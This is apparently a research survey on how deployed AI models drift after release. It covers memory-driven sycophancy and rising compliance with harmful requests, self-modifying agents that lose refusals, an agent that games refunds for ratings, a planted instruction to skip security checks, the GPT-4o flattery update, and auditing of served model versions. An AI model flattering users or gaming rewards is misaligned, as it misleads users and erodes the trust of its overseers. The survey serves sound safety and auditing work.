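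Three of the five models became more agreeable when given a profile of the user than when given the full conversations, which resembles the result for memory notes. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect did not depend on information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after artificial conversations that contained no personal details.

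The students also rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. On average, context made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model could guess the student's politics accurately, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

This is better evidence about ordinary use because the experience was real, although the researchers chose the test questions and made the profiles. It shows that two weeks of everyday questions can make some assistants more agreeable, but not that anyone came to harm. Jain and colleagues mention one ChatGPT user who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. That happened in ordinary use, but one case can't show how much the long history contributed.

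### Memory and refusals

Memory can also affect what a model refuses. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that has stored a user's conversations about hiking. When the user makes a harmful request involving fire, the assistant assumes it is about campfires and gives detailed instructions. The memories are true and harmless, but they make an innocent explanation seem more likely. Guo, Guo and colleagues call this *intent legitimation*.

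The test used ten invented users, five memory systems and five models. Each model received the same harmful requests with and without three harmless memories. Compliance rose with the memories in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The paper reports relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. The smallest was from 23.1% of requests to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2. However, GPT-4o-mini complied slightly less often with requests for private information under four of the five memory systems.

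Guo and colleagues then added conversations about a single theme, such as loneliness or money worries. Compliance rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme. An average refusal rate could therefore hide a large change for one group of users, such as people who often talk to the assistant about depression.

These experiments used harmful requests and did not involve an attack on the memory, so they are most relevant to a claim about refusals. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of the requests without memory and with 24.5% to 29.3% with it. A compliance rate measured on an empty account would therefore have been roughly half the rate for these invented users. The newest models may behave differently.

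### Answers that are safe for some people

Memory can also make a product safer, because some answers are dangerous only for particular people. A fasting plan that suits one user could seriously harm another who is recovering from anorexia. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares ratings of identical answers by evaluators who did and did not know the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the answers scored 5 out of 7 (safe) without that knowledge and 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it. Adding relevant personal details to the prompts did not close the gap, whether users or professionals chose the details.

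Models often fail to act on such details. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests whether 18 widely used models adjust to risks specific to the user, and reports an average safety score of 18.6%. The models are now old, but the test shows that claims about safe answers are ambiguous unless the tester specifies which users the answers should be safe for.

A good memory system would supply a fact when it matters and leave it out otherwise. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on both. The median model let irrelevant memories distort its answers in 53% of one set of cases, and deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 97.8% of another. These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures. They also counted a case as a failure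 if any of three answers was bad, so a model that fails 53% of cases could have a failure rate for single answers as low as 22%.

Their experiment with filtering is more useful to developers. When the system passed on only memories that closely matched the question, the average rate of irrelevant distortion fell from 50% to zero, and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But models then failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%, so the strict filter made memory safer mainly by keeping models from using it.

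### Agents that change themselves

Some research systems rewrite their own memory, tools or weights to get better at a task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this process *misevolution* when it causes harm that nobody intended. The paper's experiments differ in how much of the systems' experience was ordinary.

| What changed | Where the experience came from | Result |
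|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's memory | Three rounds of ordinary programming tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Memory of agents in sales, service, medicine and finance | 40 cases with past experiences written by the researchers | Unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without memory |
| A model's weights | Coding or planning tasks that the model generated itself | Safety scores fell for every model |
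| Tools that an agent wrote and reused | 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose security flaws | 65.5% of cases unsafe, averaged over eight models |
| Tools that an agent found online | 371 samples that the researchers made by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects | Even the best of six models rejected only 7.3% |
| The sequence of steps in a coding system | Ordinary programming problems | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

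The programming experiments are the most worrying because the agents' experience contained nothing harmful. In the last row, the improved system wrote three answers and combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that answer could also be the most dangerous. The result for tools found online is different because it depends on an attacker. It measures how well an agent spots hidden code. The best rejection rate rose to 69.0% when the researchers told the agents to check for safety.

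The changes could be gradual or sudden. Models that trained themselves gradually became less safe over 200 steps. In a customer service simulation, an agent with memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. It would have passed a test at round 50 but failed one at round 60.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%.

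A bad change can also pass to later versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted tasks for an agent that improves another agent. The tasks led the improving agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code after the experimenters replaced the planted tasks with clean ones. This was a deliberate attack, but an instruction added by accident could presumably persist too.

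### Testing an update before adopting it

A developer can try to stop such changes by testing each one before it takes effect. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report from the makers of the health assistant Kicker, describes one such procedure. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, though the procedure covers only changes to the assistant's instructions and leaves its weights and program code unchanged.

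The procedure runs the current and proposed instructions on the same cases. In many of these, an outsider emails the assistant to try to make it disclose private information or agree to something without its owner's permission. The procedure reruns any failed cases to confirm the failures, temporarily undoes parts of the change to find the cause, and tries up to two repairs. It adopts the resulting instructions only if they pass checks on risk and usefulness, and otherwise keeps the old ones.

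The researchers tried two edits on three models, and the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt them. This was a good result for Qwen3-14B, because the edits would have raised violations from 21 in 140 attacks to 39 or 55. But the researchers had made both edits risky on purpose, so the 20 rejections do not show how often the procedure would reject a harmless improvement.

In another test, repaired instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna reduced violations from 9 in 84 attacks to none. A handwritten rule about the owner's authority did equally well, so a developer who already knows the danger may not need the procedure. Even if the 84 attacks were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%. The researchers say their procedure gives no statistical guarantee.

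They also found a problem that testing instructions could not fix. They deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone, but after the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry with the itinerary reappeared. The original material and the conversation history remained, so the system could extract the same fact again. The assistant has a separate, more thorough way to forget a person, which this test did not cover. All the experiments used invented accounts, so they don't show how often any of this happens to Kicker's users.

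### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a real product involved a model that all users shared. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

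To make such an update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

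For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training rewards flattery even though neither answer has changed.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. The company's safety tests, which can block a release, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the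 positive results and released it.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update used as a reward. If people rate flattery more highly, those ratings will both train a model to flatter and make that model look better in the test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, ChatGPT had therefore run on the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again.

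Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to consider letting volunteers try trial versions, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

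OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain and colleagues have since found an effect in several models, though GPT-4o was not among them. OpenAI wrote both accounts of its own update, and neither measures how many people the update harmed. They still show that a developer can truthfully say a model passed its safety tests when none of those tests covered the behaviour that went wrong.

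### How the goblins spread

Training for one group of users can change the model for everyone. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

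OpenAI compared answers that contained the word "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with those words. OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

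OpenAI thinks a feedback loop strengthened the habit. The model wrote answers containing goblins, some of these answers became examples for later training, and the next model became more likely to mention goblins. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its programming tool Codex.

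The drift happened in ordinary use and was harmless. It was easy to notice because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. If a reward for one personality made a model slightly more willing to give dangerous advice, the change could spread the same way and take much longer to find. A developer who trains a model for one setting should therefore test it in the others too.

### Learning from users in production

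OpenAI made each of these changes in an ordinary release. In *online learning*, a developer repeatedly collects reactions to the current version, trains on them and releases the next one. A simple form of the method changes the weights *θ* after the model gives an output *y* to an input *x*:

new *θ* = *θ* + *η* × *r* × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*).

Here *r* is the reward, *η* is a small number that sets the step size, and ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) is the direction to move the weights to make that output more likely. A positive reward makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation assumes that the output came from the current weights, so the developer needs reactions to new outputs after each update. This is one reason to release new versions quickly.

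Suppose a coding model gets 3 points for each suggestion the programmer accepts, loses 1 for each one the programmer rejects, and gets 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1. The model therefore learns to make suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward doesn't depend on whether the code is secure, so if programmers accept insecure code as readily as secure code, training won't discourage the model from suggesting it.

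Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on a five-hour cycle, which is an example of online learning. OpenAI took about two days after releasing its GPT-4o update to recognise the problem with it. In that time, a company on Composer's cycle could release nine more versions, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Cursor tests every version for regressions before release, but the GPT-4o update also passed OpenAI's tests.

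Cursor is unusual. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers (Chen, Feng et al., October 2026), reports that the weights of deployed language models typically stay fixed. Memory between conversations is now a standard feature of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but separate, continually changing weights for each user are still mostly a subject of research, as are most agents that rewrite their own tools or training methods.

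There is little evidence of harmful drift in ordinary use. The GPT-4o update is the clearest case, but that change arrived in a single release rather than building up slowly in people's accounts. Among the experiments on memory, only Jain and colleagues' work used real users' conversations, and these covered just two weeks. The drop in refusals after ordinary programming tasks is a good reason to expect trouble from agents that learn for months, but nobody has yet measured how common such drops are in products.

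Repairs have been studied even less than failures. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether a system stays safe when it starts learning again after a repair. A developer who deletes a harmful memory should also check any summaries, rules or tools that the system has derived from it, and test the system again once it has gained new experience.

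## Can an outsider tell which version was tested?

Suppose a hospital reads a system card that a developer published in January and starts using the model through the developer's API in June. The hospital can rely on the card only if the model answering its requests is the one the developer tested. In criminal cases, a *chain of custody* is the record showing that the blood sample a laboratory analyses is the one collected at the crime scene. For an AI model, it is a checkable link between a published evaluation and the version people are using.

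A hospital can confirm that it is using the version that was tested only if the evaluation names an exact version, the API reports which version produced each answer, and somebody proves that the two are the same. Without that proof, the hospital has to trust the developer, because the version name in an API response is only a label that the developer's own software adds.

### What developers disclose

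In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers with public APIs on 29 questions about what they disclose after release. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run other companies' models, on four additional questions. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence, which had more than 270 entries. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples wherever all nine developers scored zero.

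| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names in the API that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to keep using one exact snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |
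| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Anthropic partly succeeds in telling outsiders which version it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest values from several internal snapshots.

The zeros mean that an outsider can't connect the results to the product, not that these companies neglect safety. Most of them clearly test their models, and a developer might keep excellent internal records and still score zero, because the scorecard covers only what is public.

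Public records of changes are patchy too. Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but they record new models and prices more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall say in one place that three developers document such changes and in another that four do. Only two developers point out which changes affect safety. None of the seven developers that offer a chatbot states which snapshot it runs on.

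### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants, which it identifies by names such as `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. If an auditor tests the dated snapshot and gets a lower refusal rate than the card reports, OpenAI's figure may be wrong, or the auditor may have tested a different version. OpenAI could remove the doubt about versions by adding a line to the card that names the snapshot it tested.

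DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` pointed to ten successive releases between May 2024 and December 2025. DeepSeek disclosed these updates in its *Change Log*, which gives a name and date for each. But anyone who tested the alias from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have tested three models, because DeepSeek replaced the model on the 22nd and again on the 29th. An eleventh release followed in April 2026, when DeepSeek also announced that it would retire the alias in July. DeepSeek has also changed the model behind the newer, more specific-sounding name `deepseek-v4-flash`. It put a retrained model behind that name in July and has routed it to V4.1 Flash since September.

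An alias can also select different models on the same day. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows that the alias `opus` selects Opus 5.5 for customers who connect through Google Cloud's platform and Opus 4.6 for those who use Microsoft Foundry.

The same model can also differ between hosts. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI states that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq runs the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Together was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this kind of detail, which at least shows that publishing it is practical.

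### A second audit

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 providers met its standard for a full chain of custody. The standard also requires a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to retesting or narrows an earlier safety claim. It is useful that the two audits agree, but both looked only at public information, so they would have missed any proof that a developer had shown privately to a regulator.

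The paper also reports four small tests, or probes, of deployed systems. The first looked at answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a tester who counts only refusals could misread. The second compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3 (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). The third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in each of these respects.

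The probes can't show why responses differ. If DeepSeek V3 refuses a request on one host and answers it on another, the hosts may be running different snapshots, or they may have compressed the weights differently or added their own prompts and filters. A difference between languages could come from the model's training or from a filter that works better in English. To find the cause, a tester would have to change one part of the system at a time, and usually only the company that runs it can do that.

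### Comparing answers with a reference model

An outsider who can't inspect a system can still compare its answers with those of a known model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a standard kind of statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution.

They gave a model 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each. They did the same with a reference copy of the model. The similarity of two continuations is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test then calculates

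*D* = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

If both groups come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose the averages are 12, 14 and 11, so *D* is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. To check whether this could be luck, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates *D*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

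In trials with known changes, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across the changes tried. It was much less likely to detect a model whose weights had only been rounded from 32 bits to 16. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia.

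Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the 1% false alarm rate the team set, 31 endpoints serving those weights would have produced less than one false alarm on average. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the team published its code and data, so others can check the result.

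A failed test shows that a model is different, but not whether it is worse. Larger values of *D* were only moderately associated with larger differences in coding accuracy. A hospital whose host fails the test should therefore repeat the safety tests rather than assume the model has become dangerous.

A dishonest host can make substitution much harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a host that sends only some of its requests to a cheaper model. Because *D* is a squared distance, sending a fifth of requests to the cheaper model reduces *D* to a twenty-fifth of what it would be if every request went there, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to notice. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025)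 reduces this risk with prompts that look like ordinary use, each sent only once.

According to *AgentProv* (2026), honest hosts can also fail tests of a model's text, because the system prompts they add can make it look as if they have substituted another model. The paper proposes instead comparing which tools the model chooses, because system prompts affect those choices much less. A failed text test caused by a system prompt is a false alarm if the safety claim is about the weights, but if the claim is about the serving system, the test has found a real change that could affect what the system refuses.

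### Watching for changes

A cheaper approach is to compare an endpoint's responses with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

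The researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also works only where the API returns probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

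*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. A model gives each token a score *z* and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens both score 2, each has a 50% chance. If an update raises one score to 2.01, that token's chance rises to only about 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001. A change too small to notice in normal use can therefore make the model stop alternating between two answers.

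Chauvin and colleagues used up to five such prompts per endpoint and sent each one three times a day. They needed several prompts because an unchanged model that is equally likely to choose either of two tokens will still give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, although these were inexpensive models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that testers may need to find new prompts after each change, and uses a fixed set instead.

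### When the weights are secret

A tester can download a Llama model's weights from Meta and run a reference copy. Outsiders normally can't download the weights of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, so their only reference is the developer's own API.

Outsiders can expose some fakes by comparing a reseller's answers with those from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on sets of mathematics and science questions. But the comparison can't show whether OpenAI's own GPT-5 is the version described in the system card. Similarly, monitoring can show that a model has changed since Monday, but not whether Monday's model was the one the developer tested.

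Safety testers could narrow this gap by also saving a sample of the model's answers to ordinary prompts when they run the test. Anyone with the sample could later check whether the API still gave similar answers. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes something similar for research papers whose main results depend on a hosted model. Each paper would come with a small set of probes and a machine-readable record of where its results came from.

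*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the answers sampled. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their factual knowledge, cautions that a failure shows only that an endpoint is inconsistent with the reference under the test conditions.

### What a hash can prove

A hash lets an outsider compare versions exactly instead of statistically. Replicate, a model host, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version months later.

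Abraham and Bucknall describe this as a way to verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. It works only if Replicate runs the version it names. Customers can't compute the hash themselves, so a dishonest host could report one hash and run another model. The system is much better at preventing honest mistakes, such as testing an alias that somebody has since redirected.

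Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation and either special hardware or cryptography. Cai and colleagues discuss *trusted execution environments*, protected parts of a processor that can sign a statement of what they have loaded. An outsider could compare that statement with the hash in an evaluation. Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights. However, one such method takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, according to Chauvin and colleagues (2025).

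Even perfect proof about the weights does not verify the prompts and filters. Anthropic tells customers that if a model with a stable ID starts behaving unexpectedly, the most likely cause is an update to the infrastructure around it. The companies attributed the 2025 faults with Grok and Claude to changes of this kind.

*the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that about one refusal in ten on one route to a model cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt. This never happened on another route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of software may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

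Developers could also hash their prompts, filters and settings, and publish the hashes without revealing the contents. Outsiders could then tell, for example, that a filter changed on 3 March, but not whether it became stricter. If a product routes requests among several models, the developer would also have to attach the right hashes to each answer, because two requests sent a second apart may go to different models.

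### Three triggers for disclosure

To specify what a developer should do once a change is known, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | Example | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model refuses far fewer requests in a fixed safety test, or gains a dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
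| Component change | The developer replaces a system prompt, filter, router or tool | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The triggers would catch different problems. When a compiler bug affected Claude's choice of words, Anthropic would have had no component change to announce because nobody knew about the bug, but a regular check for drift might have found it. xAI would have had to disclose its change to Grok's prompt even if every test score had stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 might not have set off the capability trigger, since none of the required tests measured sycophancy, but a broad check for drift would have been more likely to catch the problem.

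The proposal's list of components covers the software around the model but not the model's weights. A developer might therefore have to disclose a small edit to a system prompt but not a round of retraining that stayed just below the other two thresholds. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap. The thresholds are harder to settle, because Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations and leave open how much drift should count.

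Abraham and Bucknall also warn that developers may optimise for the test set. Suppose a regulator uses 1,000 fixed prompts, and a developer trains each update until the model refuses 98% of them. The model's refusal rate for other harmful requests could meanwhile fall to 90% without setting off a trigger. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. A tester with 300 secret prompts would expect about 30 failures, rather than the 6 expected at a 98% refusal rate, and would easily notice the difference. They therefore suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders prompts that the developer hasn't seen, though they don't expect either measure to remove the problem.

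Outsiders may need permission to run such tests. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid customers to use the service for competing products. This restriction is weaker but could be applied to some evaluators. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers would have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

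## When does a change call for a new assessment?

Abraham and Bucknall's triggers are only a proposal, but the European Union and California already have rules about when a changed model needs a new assessment or report. The rules differ mainly in when a changed model still counts as the same model.

### One model for life

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as the risk that a model helps someone build biological weapons or carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

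The Act does not specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of a new one, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

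For the original provider, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Whatever the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and distil their models in overlapping rounds, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. (To distil a model is to train another one on its outputs.)

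A developer could therefore double a model's training compute over a year and release the results under four different names without creating a second model. A system continually trained on users' reactions for ten years would also remain one model. The developer's duties last as long as the model does, so it has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously. This approach also avoids the difficulty that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in defining a "new" model, because the developer has to assess whether the risk has changed, whatever the model is called.

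### The one-third line

Different rules apply to a *downstream modifier*, someone who changes a model they did not originally develop. The Commission treats modifiers as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

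For many large language models, training compute *C* is approximately

*C* = 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is made up of about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 21 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, or 20,000 discharge letters of 500 tokens each, the fine-tuning takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/700,000 of that threshold.

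The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the threshold is a third of the original amount of training data. The hospital would need 7 trillion tokens, or 14 billion letters, to reach it.

The Commission set its threshold relative to the original model's compute, at one third, because fine-tuning on the same data takes ten times as much compute if the model is ten times as large. A fixed number would therefore be stricter for people who modify large models. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, did use a fixed number. Fine-tuning a covered model with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a derivative, for which the original developer kept its responsibilities, whereas more fine-tuning could have produced a new covered model. The bill's threshold is 30% of the original model's compute if that model took 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the Commission's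 third, but only 3% if it took 10²⁷.

Modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. For the model with 400 billion weights, this is about a fifth of the threshold that would apply if its developer had published its training compute.

A modifier whose change reaches the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

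It can also be unclear who the modifier is. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests control over the weights may be an important factor.

### What the line misses

The line is meant to determine who takes on a provider's duties, and it does this reasonably well. A hospital that teaches a model its house style should not have to test the model for weapons risks as a result. The European Commission says it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation.

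But the line is a poor guide to whether a safety result still holds. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. If a similar attack on the 400-billion-weight model took 10,000 tokens, its compute would be 700 million times below the line. Changing a model's prompts, tools or memories, or giving it more time to reason, uses no training compute. The line can also miss distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute that trained the larger model, even though the smaller one may acquire some of its abilities.

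The guidelines don't state outright how to count the compute used in a merge for the one-third test. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations on further training of the 400-billion-weight model, and a hobbyist then averages the result with the original. The averaging takes about two operations per weight, or less than 10¹² in total, which is trillions of times below the line. But under the guidelines, a model's *cumulative* compute includes the compute that trained any weights used in a merge. If the one-third test works the same way, the hobbyist's modification counts as 2 × 10²⁵ operations and is over the line.

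Somebody still has to assess changes below the threshold, and the Commission's reasoning suggests that the original provider should do it. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that this provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the systemic risk. That implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap attacks on the model's refusals. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the sort of test this would require.

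However, the provider of a model without systemic risk has no duty to look for such effects. An assessment of systemic risk also wouldn't show whether the hospital's tool leaves allergies out of summaries. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems built on general-purpose models, and medical device law may also apply.

### Five reasons to update a report

Providers can demonstrate that they meet their systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories to write a Model Report before release that explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Under the Code's Measure 7.6, a signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code gives five examples:

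- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance as undermining its explanation has come true.
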